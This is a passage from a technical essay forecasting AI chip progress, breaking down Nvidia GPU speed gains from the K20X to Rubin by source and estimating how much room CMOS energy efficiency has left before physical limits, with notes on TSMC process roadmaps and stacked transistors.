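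The 2024 version of the claim is that chip performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 to 20,000 trillion for the B200. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit operations in 2016 with 4-bit operations in 2024 and uses only five chips. The highest rate in their data is 73% a year, so mixing number formats nearly doubles the apparent rate.

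Speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the step from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four in the B200 figure. The figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which accounts for another factor of two. Correcting for both reduces it from 20,000 to 2,500, or about 130 times the P100's speed, and lengthens the doubling time to 1.1 years. Even this rate is too fast for a forecast, because the series starts the year before Tensor Cores arrived.

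### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has split the gains in the company's chips by cause. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared the 2012 K20X with the 2022 H100 at running trained AI models. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
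| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The totals agree with Nvidia's published speeds, which are 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X, 4,000 trillion for the H100 and 20,000 trillion for the B200. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, gives the same four factors for the H100. But the H100's 4,000 trillion counts 8-bit operations, including those the chip skips because they involve zeros. Its dense 16-bit speed, which excludes skipped operations, is about 1,000 trillion, or 250 times the K20X's 32-bit speed.

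**Number formats.** A chip stores a non-integer number as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and digits that set the precision. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the digits cuts the work about fourfold. Dally's figures for the 45 nm process roughly confirm this. A multiplication and an addition together take 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at 32 bits and 1.5 at 16 bits, a factor of 3.1, and the circuits shrink by a factor of four.

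Published speeds rise less than that. The H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, partly because halving a number's length only halves the work of moving it. At that rate, the step from 32 bits to 8 gave a factor of about four, and the rest of Dally's factor of sixteen came from other sources. In his total for the B200, Dally counts the next step, from 8 bits to 4, as only a doubling, but Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk in Singapore, called it almost fourfold. The size of each factor therefore depends on how he divides the total gain among its sources, although the product of the factors does not.

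**Complex instructions.** Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. This takes about 30 picojoules however much arithmetic the instruction does, so an instruction that does more arithmetic uses less overhead energy per operation.

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic (picojoules) | Arithmetic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 5% |
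| Four of each | 6 | 17% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication (2017) | 110 | 79% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication (2018) | 160 | 84% |

The matrix instruction of 2017 performs 128 operations at once. Including the overhead, energy per operation fell from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, so Dally's figure of 12.5 is plausible. We know the ceiling of this S-curve without estimating it from data, because arithmetic can't take more than 100% of the energy. Dally puts the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would raise efficiency by only about 12%.

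**Sparsity.** Many of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are close to zero. Developers can set half of the model's weights to exactly zero and retrain the rest to compensate. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip the zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Dally spent four or five years looking for a way to use irregular patterns of zeros, but they disrupt the regular flow of data that fast hardware needs. Because developers normally remove weights after a model has learned them, forecasts of training compute should use dense speeds, which exclude the gain from skipping zeros.

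**Manufacturing.** Dally measured the contribution of new processes by performance per watt. A threefold gain over 12 years is a doubling every 7.6 years, within the five to nine years implied by published measurements of arithmetic circuits. By the B200, chip speed had risen about 5,000-fold but efficiency only 1,250-fold, so the remaining factor of four came from drawing more power.

This method understates how much manufacturing mattered. Smaller formats and better instructions reduced the number of transistors needed for each arithmetic unit, but Nvidia still needed more transistors to put more units on a chip.

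### From the A100 to the B200, and on to Rubin

Comparing the chips at one number format shows how much those extra transistors contributed. Dally's slides for the ACM, a society for computer scientists, list the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s and 400 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues derived figures of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and 1,000 watts for the B200 from Nvidia's specifications for multi-GPU servers. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion, and Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) reports that it has 336 billion transistors. Lockwood describes Rubin, like the B200, as two dies of the largest size that lithography allows.

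| | A100 (2020) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Transistors (billions) | 54.2 | 208 | 336 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 826 | up to 1,716 | up to 1,716 |
| Density (millions per mm²) | 66 | at least 121 | at least 196 |
| Speed per billion transistors (trillion FLOP/s) | 5.8 | 10.8 | 11.9 |

Dividing each column by the one before it separates the sources:

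| Source | A100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| More silicon | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Denser silicon | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| More work per transistor | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Total gain in speed | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Each source supplied about a third of the gain from the A100 to the B200, measured in logarithms. If the B200's dies are slightly smaller than the maximum, area contributed a little less and density a little more. Either way, about two-thirds of the gain came from having more transistors. Dally's small factor for manufacturing is compatible with this, because new processes have increased the number of transistors much faster than they have reduced the energy each one uses.

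Work per transistor improves irregularly. The A100 was no better than the V100, which delivered 5.9 trillion FLOP/s per billion transistors, so nearly all the progress since 2017 came with later chips. Part of that progress came from shifting circuits away from 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need but AI does not. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked at 67 trillion FLOP/s with the H100 in 2022, and Rubin's is about half that.

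The same 7.2-fold gain also splits into higher power and better efficiency. The B200 draws 2.5 times as much power as the A100 and does 2.9 times as much work per watt. Efficiency therefore doubled every 2.6 years, close to the rate for leading supercomputers, and extra power accounts for nearly half of the gain.

Rubin's improvement looks very different in the headlines. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which Nvidia's specifications label as sparse, with a dense figure of 10,000 trillion for Blackwell, the B200's generation. That makes the gain fivefold, but it is 2.5-fold if both figures are sparse and 3.5-fold if both are dense. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the 3.5-fold figure for training.

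Even a 3.5-fold gain is twice the gain at 16 bits, because Nvidia devoted more of Rubin's circuits to small formats. Rubin's dense 4-bit speed is almost nine times its 16-bit speed, whereas the usual doubling for each halving of the bits would make it four times. Developers get the larger gain only if they can train in 4 bits. At 16 bits, the doubling time between these two chips is 2.4 years.

### What each source has left

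Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed, those two would make chips four times faster. The practical limit may come sooner, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

Nvidia's 4-bit format already relies on extra techniques to stay accurate. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number effectively takes 4.5 bits. Engineers also clip rare extreme values, which lets them place the 16 available values closer together where most of the numbers lie. According to Dally, clipping makes 4-bit numbers almost as accurate as 6-bit ones.

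He expects future chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits" and points out that some codes average less than one bit per symbol. Such codes would reduce storage and data movement, but a chip normally has to decode a number before multiplying it. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. They doubt that the trends they measured will continue, and give smaller formats and multi-die packages as examples of short-term solutions.

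Dally is more optimistic and sees "room for a bunch of doublings" after 4-bit formats. In his 2024 slides, he estimates that hardware efficiency can still improve about tenfold through better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined. Dally knows Nvidia's unreleased designs, but he also has a commercial reason to promise further gains. If he is right, the industry would use up that tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, in about four years at the pace of the previous twelve.

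Die area has almost no room left to grow, because Nvidia's largest dies have been close to the lithography limit since 2017. To add much more silicon to a GPU, Nvidia now has to use more dies, as it did with the B200, which has two. Nvidia had put two dies on one board as early as 2012, but the connection between them was so slow that they worked as separate GPUs. The B200's dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, which is fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU.

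A package has no fixed maximum number of dies, but each die needs power and produces heat. In *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, Liang (2025) lists multi-die packages among the ways to make a single machine faster and notes that demands on power delivery and cooling have risen significantly. If 16-bit speed kept doubling every 1.43 years while efficiency doubled every 2.6, power per package would have to double about every 3.2 years, from 1,000 watts in 2024 to about 9,000 in 2034. Engineers may find ways to cool such a package, as they did when processors outgrew air cooling, but the data centre also has to supply the electricity. Nvidia already plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts each once the rest of the site is included.

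Because growth rates add, we can estimate how much progress would slow if some of these sources stopped contributing. From the A100 to Rubin, dense 16-bit speed rose 12.8-fold in six years, doubling every 1.6 years. Density contributed a factor of 3.0, while area and work per transistor contributed about 2.1 each. If packages stayed at two dies and work per transistor stopped improving, density alone would double speed every 3.8 years. That is less than half the pace since 2020, but still much faster than the ten-year doubling time that marks an end to progress. A package with four dies would double speed once more but use about twice the power.

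## Estimating the physical room left

Transistor density and energy efficiency both have physical limits. Dividing a limit by today's value gives the room left, and a doubling time converts that room into years:

years = log₂(limit / present value) × doubling time

If the physical limit is ten times the present value, for example, 3.3 doublings remain, which take ten years at a three-year doubling time. The limit and the present value must describe the same quantity in the same number format.

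A chip has to satisfy every limit at once, so progress stops at the nearest one. Physics World describes general computation as approaching saturation because of fundamental limits, while MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) argues that the laws of physics leave plenty of room for improvement. These claims can both be true, because silicon transistors can be close to their own limits while the limits on any possible computer remain very far away.

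### Transistor size

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected estimates of how small a transistor can get. The smallest possible gate is between 0.5 nm, about the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal, and 3 nm. A whole transistor is typically about five times as wide as its gate, which gives a minimum width of 2.5 to 15 nm. Gates in a 3 nm process are 48 nm apart. Density scales with the inverse square of the spacing, so it could still rise between 10-fold and 370-fold.

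The lower figure is more credible because of tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. The chance of this rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner, by about 25-fold per nanometre in a simple quantum calculation for an electron in silicon and a barrier of half an electronvolt. If the barrier were 0.5 nm thick, about a fifth of the electrons would get through a transistor that was meant to be off.

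Industry plans fall well short of even a tenfold increase in density. In the 2022 roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, gate spacing shrinks only to 38 nm by 2037. If the other dimension shrank in proportion, density would rise 1.6-fold in 15 years, a doubling time of 22 years. At that rate, shrinking the gate spacing would no longer count as progress under the ten-year test.

Tighter layouts could provide some further gains. The H100's transistors are about 100 nm apart on average, so each takes up more than four times the area it would at a 48 nm spacing in both directions. Koomey still lists smaller logic switches among the ways to improve computing.

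### The 60-millivolt rule

The leakage that stopped voltages from falling grew about tenfold for each 100-millivolt reduction in threshold voltage. Even in a perfect transistor, a tenfold change in current would take at least 60 millivolts at room temperature, because the number of electrons with enough heat energy to cross a barrier falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time the barrier rises by kT/q. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is 26 millivolts, and 26 × ln(10) is about 60. Only a transistor that switches by some means other than raising and lowering such a barrier could avoid this minimum.

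The theoretical minimum supply voltage for a working circuit is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor would pass only four times as much current when on as when off. Practical minimums are much higher. Studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages they switch so slowly that the energy lost to leakage outweighs the energy saved. Another estimate is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current.

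Processors now run at about 0.7 volts, and switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Running at 0.5 volts would halve the energy. Running at 0.2 volts would cut it to a twelfth but make the chip much slower.

### Heat in stacked chips

Manufacturers can also fit more transistors into a package by stacking layers of circuits. But the surface that carries away the heat stays the same size, so four equal layers send four times as much heat through it as one layer would. Heat from the lower layers also has to pass through the layers above.

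Suppose each layer releases 100 watts per square centimetre, the only cooling is at the top, and each joint between layers adds 5°C for every 100 watts per square centimetre that crosses it. With two layers, the bottom one is 5°C hotter than the top one. With four layers the difference is 5 + 10 + 15 = 30°C, and with eight it is 140°C. The difference grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

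A heat output of 100 watts per square centimetre is realistic for an AI chip. AgentWiki, an unofficial reference site, gives Rubin's maximum power as 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on operating mode. If all of that came from its two dies, they would release 105 to 134 watts per square centimetre, though the memory accounts for part of it. Without better cooling, doubling the number of layers in a stacked chip requires each layer to use half the power or less, so stacking depends on progress in efficiency. Pumping coolant between the layers would help, but the channels take up space and lengthen the connections.

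### The energy cost of moving data

A chip uses energy to charge its wires as well as its transistors. Wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Smaller transistors therefore save energy on wiring only if they shorten the wires or allow a lower voltage.

Ho and colleagues list typical energies of 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip and 5 for fetching one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations, so chips save energy by using each fetched number many times.

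Rubin's memory can deliver 22 terabytes per second. At 5 picojoules per bit, moving that much data would take 880 watts, or about two-fifths of the chip's power. Even if everything else on the chip used no energy, the chip's efficiency at full memory speed would improve only 2.0- to 2.6-fold. The true share is probably smaller, because the 5-picojoule figure predates Rubin's memory, and programs that reuse data more need less bandwidth.

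This limit comes from engineering rather than physics, and designers can move it by placing memory closer to the arithmetic units. In IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026), Paul Detterer of the Belgian research institute imec argues for AI hardware that wastes less energy moving data.

### The efficiency limit of CMOS

Ho and colleagues combined the costs of switching and wiring into one estimate for CMOS:

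energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
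| Capacitance (picofarads per centimetre) | 0.2 to 2 |
| Average wire length (nm) | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 to 0.6 |

A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. Typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten.

Switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, which allows roughly 9,000 trillion operations per joule. Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations from the ranges. Their central estimate was lower, at 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, because one of the two energies is usually well above its midpoint and makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

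To compare this limit with the H100, which performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in long multiplication. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, so the limit at 16 bits is 290 trillion operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

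The estimate is probably optimistic. It mainly covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory. It also omits leakage, on the grounds that modern transistors leak very little, but the 60-millivolt rule means a chip can't combine the lowest voltage, the lowest leakage and today's speed. At 0.1 volts, even a perfect transistor passes only 46 times as much current when on as when off. If it leaks as little as Ho and colleagues think possible, it needs about two microseconds to charge a medium-length wire, or about 4,000 of the H100's clock cycles.

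The limit applies only to chips that work broadly as they do now. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes, computing inside memory and reversible logic, any of which might exceed it.

### The room above current AI chips

Nvidia lists Rubin's training speed as 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and half that at 8 bits. It lists Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of the B200's design, at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* puts that chip's power at 1,400 watts. The table divides speed by power and compares the result with the CMOS limit for the same number format.

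| Chip | Bits | Operations per joule (trillions) | CMOS limit (trillions) | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1.4 | 290 | 207-fold |
| B200 | 16 | 2.3 | 290 | 130-fold |
| Rubin | 16 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 290 | 130- to 170-fold |
| Rubin | 8 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 1,200 | 120- to 150-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4 | 11 | 4,700 | 440-fold |
| Rubin | 4 | 15 to 19 | 4,700 | 240- to 310-fold |

At 16 bits, energy efficiency could still improve about 150-fold. Rubin's power figures are unofficial, but Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site gives a similar result. Counting all the power the site uses, its 40,000 GPUs would perform 1.6 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 180-fold improvement. On these figures, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 at 16 bits and is faster only because it uses more power.

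The room is larger at 4 bits because Rubin is only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the model assumes that the limit quadruples. That assumption fits arithmetic better than data movement, so the model may overstate the room at 4 bits. Mixing formats causes a much bigger error. Dividing the 4-bit limit by Rubin's 16-bit efficiency would give more than 2,000-fold room, which is 16 times too much.

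### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k × ln(W), so the reset lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy can't fall, which means that the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Releasing heat Q at temperature T adds entropy of Q/T, and therefore:

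Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27°C), this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026) points out that the derivation does not mention semiconductors or transistors, so the limit applies to any machine that erases bits. Ordinary logic does this constantly. Works in Progress explains that a logical operation on two bits reduces four possible inputs to two possible outputs, so the output alone doesn't determine the input.

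Rubin uses about 6 × 10^-14 joules for a 4-bit operation, 20 million times the Landauer limit. If the operation switches 30 to 300 transistors, each switch uses 70,000 to 700,000 times the limit. MIT Technology Review's estimate of the gap, as reported in *Media Monitor* (2026), is also less than six orders of magnitude.

Ordinary chips can't use all of that room, because at the Landauer limit heat would constantly flip bits at random. The chance of a flip is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A chip like the H100, with 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, has about 5 × 10^27 chances for an error each year. Keeping the expected number of errors to one a year requires an E of about 64 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit. This is within the range that Ho and colleagues' model uses for a transistor switch.

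Cooling the chip lowers kT but doesn't avoid the problem. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports a 2026 experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that stored a bit in a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor at 4.2 kelvin. The researchers estimate that the device could work at five times the Landauer limit for that temperature. They based the estimate partly on simulations and did not measure an erasure, and one of the three peer reviewers opposed publication.

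A perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. Even if the estimate is right, including that work brings the bit's energy use to five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling gains nothing relative to Landauer's minimum. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than a perfect one.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both are 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and Toffoli gates with suitable inputs can make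 up any logic circuit.

To get below the Landauer limit, a reversible chip would also have to recover nearly all the energy in its signals. If a signal holds 10^-16 joules, at the low end for current gates, the chip must return more than 99.997% of it to the power supply. Circuits can recover energy by changing voltages gradually instead of abruptly, and taking ten times as long cuts the loss about tenfold. But leakage continues throughout the longer operation. The chip must also either store its intermediate results or run the calculation backwards to clear them.

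Slower circuits also make reversible computing expensive. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of running it at full power for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip cost the same and ran at a tenth of the speed, a buyer would have to spend $300,000 on ten of them to match one H100, and would save at most $3,000 of electricity. Reversible computing would make economic sense only if chips became far cheaper relative to electricity or the speed penalty almost disappeared. Frank (2002) notes in *The Physical Limits of Computing* that reversible and quantum computers have some basic limits of their own.

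### Lloyd's ultimate limits

In a paper published in 2000, Lloyd calculated how fast any computer could run under the known laws of physics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy gives 9 × 10^16 joules and a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. That is 35 orders of magnitude above Rubin's 16-bit speed, the same gap that *Media Monitor* reports from an MIT Technology Review article. Closing it would take more than 230 years at a two-year doubling time, and Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee these limits will ever be reached. The limits can rule out endless exponential growth, but they don't help forecast progress by 2035 or 2050.

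### From room to years

The CMOS limit is close enough to be useful for forecasting. The table assumes 150-fold room for improvement for Rubin at 16 bits, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and a rounded 200-fold for the H100. Leading supercomputers have doubled their efficiency every two and a half years, which falls between the first two rates in the table. The last rate, a doubling every 6.5 years, is roughly what TSMC's newest manufacturing process offers without better chip design.

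| Room left | Doublings | Years at 2 per doubling | Years at 3 | Years at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 15 | 32 |
| 150-fold | 7.2 | 14 | 22 | 47 |
| 200-fold | 7.6 | 15 | 23 | 50 |
| 750-fold | 9.6 | 19 | 29 | 62 |

Each figure is an upper bound on how long CMOS efficiency can keep doubling at that rate, if the estimate of the limit is right. The calculation leaves out manufacturing costs, heat and a lack of funding, any of which could slow the pace much sooner. If memory kept using 880 of Rubin's watts, the remaining 2.0- to 2.6-fold improvement would take only three or four years at a doubling time of 2.6 years.

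Some progress could continue past these dates, because slower progress uses up the room more slowly. Suppose efficiency follows a logistic curve that starts with room for a 200-fold improvement and a two-year doubling time. After 15 years, efficiency reaches half its ceiling and its growth rate has halved, but the doubling time only passes ten years in about year 19.

The limit also sets a minimum cost for computing, even if chips become almost free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. At the CMOS limit, that is enough for about 10^22 16-bit operations, compared with roughly 7 × 10^19 on Rubin.

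## Judging whether the next chip technologies will arrive and pay

Chips like Rubin could in principle become about 150 times as energy-efficient, but only if manufacturers develop better transistors and customers find them worth the price. Most of the proposed successors to today's transistors already work in a laboratory, so a forecast depends on how close each one is to volume production and how much it will cost to make at that scale.

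### Five stages from laboratory to product

A new chip technology has to pass five stages:

1. **Demonstrated device.** A laboratory makes a transistor, or prints a pattern, that behaves as intended.
2. **Working circuit.** Many such devices work together, usually in a block of SRAM or a ring oscillator, a loop of switches that engineers use to measure speed.
3. **Pilot production.** A factory makes complete chips on full-size wafers and measures the yield, the share of chips that work.
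4. **Volume production.** Customers sell products that contain the chips.
5. **Cost per useful operation.** The new chips do a customer's work more cheaply than the old ones, after counting their price, their electricity and the cost of redesigning products for them.

The Japanese start-up Rapidus shows how long the second stage can take. It measured working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and planned to have working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026, but it has reportedly missed that target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). The company has since postponed some of its chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later. It says this is because customers' requirements have become more complex, according to UA.News' *Rapidus delays some advanced chip production until 2029*, but trouble with the SRAM would also delay the chips.

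Three earlier technologies give a rough idea of the timing. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer lines. The FinFET replaced the flat transistor with an upright silicon fin that has a gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel.

| Technology | First device or image | Working circuit | Volume production | Years from first device | Years from working circuit |
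|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2008 | 2019 | 33 | 11 |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2006 | 2011 | 22 | 5 |
| Gate-all-around | 1988 | 2018 | 2022 | 34 | 4 |

The circuit dates are for an AMD and IBM test chip with one EUV layer, for Intel's FinFET memory cells, and for Samsung's gate-all-around SRAM. Samsung was also the first to sell gate-all-around chips. TSMC started three years later, so its last gap is seven years.

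The date of a technology's first working circuit is a better guide to when it will reach volume production than the date of its first device. The earlier date is little help because manufacturers had no reason to adopt a harder process while the old transistors were still improving. After the first working circuit, new transistors took four to seven years to reach volume production, and EUV lithography took eleven, largely because its light source was too dim for a factory.

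All three of these technologies succeeded, so they show how long success takes but not how often it happens. Chip makers also spent heavily on lithography at a wavelength of 157 nm and on wafers 450 mm across, neither of which reached volume production.

### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC's current N2 process uses nanosheets, a form of gate-all-around transistor with several flat strips of silicon stacked inside one gate. Designers can choose the width of the strips to suit each circuit, since wider strips carry more current but use more power. N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026).

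TSMC announced its upcoming manufacturing processes in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026). N2P is an improved version of N2 with the same logic density.

| Process | Volume production | Main change | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | Power from the back | 7–10% more chip density and 15–20% less power than N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | Second-generation nanosheets | 23% more logic density and 25–30% less power than N2 |
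| A13 | 2029 | A14 with slightly smaller dimensions | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14's transistors with power from the back | No figures yet |

In November TSMC confirmed the 23% gain in logic density and narrowed A14's date to the second half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). That is between two and a half and just over three years after N2, so logic density would double every 8 to 11 years. Including A13, which TSMC lists as 30% denser than N2P, gives about the same rate up to 2029. At the rate of improvement from TSMC's 5 nm to 3 nm process, density would double about every four years.

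Whole chips gain slightly less. TSMC calculates "chip density" for a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, and by that measure A14 is 1.2 times as dense as N2. N2 was only about 15% denser than N3E, the 3 nm process that entered volume production in late 2023. If A13's 6% shrink applies to the whole chip, density will rise 1.46-fold between 2023 and 2029, doubling about every 11 years. That would only just meet the definition of an end to progress, and rounding in TSMC's figures could bring the doubling time back under ten years.

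Energy efficiency is improving faster. A 25–30% cut in power over about three years means efficiency doubles every six or seven years, roughly the same rate as in the previous step.

A16 is TSMC's first process to deliver power from the back of the chip. In an ordinary chip, current passes down through 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors, which wastes energy and takes up space that signal wires could use. With backside power, the factory thins the wafer and connects the supply from below. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that Intel connects the supply to the transistors' contacts, whereas TSMC connects it directly to their source and drain, the two ends of the channel. TSMC's method is harder to manufacture but saves more space. With either method, most of the gain comes only once, because the power wiring can't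 be moved to the back again.

TSMC had planned A16 for 2026. Kevin Zhang said that the process would be ready that year but that customers would not need large volumes until 2027. If he is right, the delay to 2027 reflects demand rather than a technical problem. A12 should follow for AI processors in 2029. Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 by as much as A14 improves on N2. If it does, the density of TSMC's AI processes will double about every ten years, the same rate as for its phone processes.

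None of these processes uses High-NA lithography, the next version of EUV. High-NA machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, so they can print lines 8 nm wide instead of 13 nm. N2's finest wires repeat every 22 nm, so each line is about 11 nm wide, which is too fine for one exposure on a current machine. Manufacturers use several exposures or other extra steps instead. High-NA would mainly save steps, so it pays only if that saves more than the machine costs. TSMC doesn't plan to use it through 2029, and Kevin Zhang called it "very, very expensive".

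Intel, by contrast, plans to use High-NA for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028. The technology is between pilot and volume production. imec (2026) received one of the newest machines in March and expected to have it fully qualified by the end of the year.

High-NA machines also have a drawback for large AI chips, because one exposure covers only 429 square millimetres, half the area that current machines cover. Their optics shrink the mask pattern fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, while current machines shrink it fourfold in both. Nvidia would have to split its largest dies in two or join two exposures very precisely.

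### Transistors stacked on each other

Manufacturers now place the two transistors of each CMOS pair, called n-type and p-type, side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. The maximum area this saves depends on how many transistors can be paired. Most logic uses equal numbers of each type, so stacking could at best halve its area. An SRAM cell usually has four n-type transistors and two p-type ones, so stacking cuts the positions it needs from six to four and its area by at most a third.

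The claims for CFET are close to these limits. Intel reports that its experiments shrank logic by 30% to 50%, and TSMC has made SRAM cells about 30% smaller than comparable nanosheet cells. A 50% shrink would double logic density once. Doubling it again would require more layers, each of which adds manufacturing steps and heat.

CFET has reached the second stage, a working circuit. TSMC has demonstrated a ring oscillator with about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The three earlier technologies reached volume production 4 to 11 years after their first working circuits. If CFET does the same, it should reach volume production between about 2030 and 2037.

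The lower transistor is especially hard to make because the factory has to build another one above it and then connect it from below. *CFETの足を引っ張るPMOSを救え！ imecが提案する新絶縁層と、あえて精度を緩める「Notch Alignment」の妙手* (大原, 2026) reports that imec found the silicon-germanium at the ends of the lower transistor grew by different amounts from device to device, which weakened the transistor's performance. imec's remedy is an extra insulating layer that stops the growth at a fixed depth. It adds few steps, but engineers need many such fixes before they can make billions of matching transistor pairs.

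IBM demonstrated a stacked design, Nanostack, in June 2026 and said that volume production could begin in five years at the earliest. 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reports this and notes that no company has announced a production schedule for CFET. IBM no longer runs leading-edge factories, so it would need a partner. IBM showed a 2 nm test chip in May 2021, and more than five years later Rapidus, which is developing that technology for production, still had no commercial chips. It is therefore better to treat 2031 as the earliest possible date for volume production than as a forecast.

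In May 2026 Huawei proposed a scaling rule that the Chinese press calls 韬定律, roughly "Tao's law", along with a technique named logic folding. This folds blocks of logic over one another instead of stacking the two transistors in each pair. The method has reached volume production in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. According to 快科技, it raised density by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

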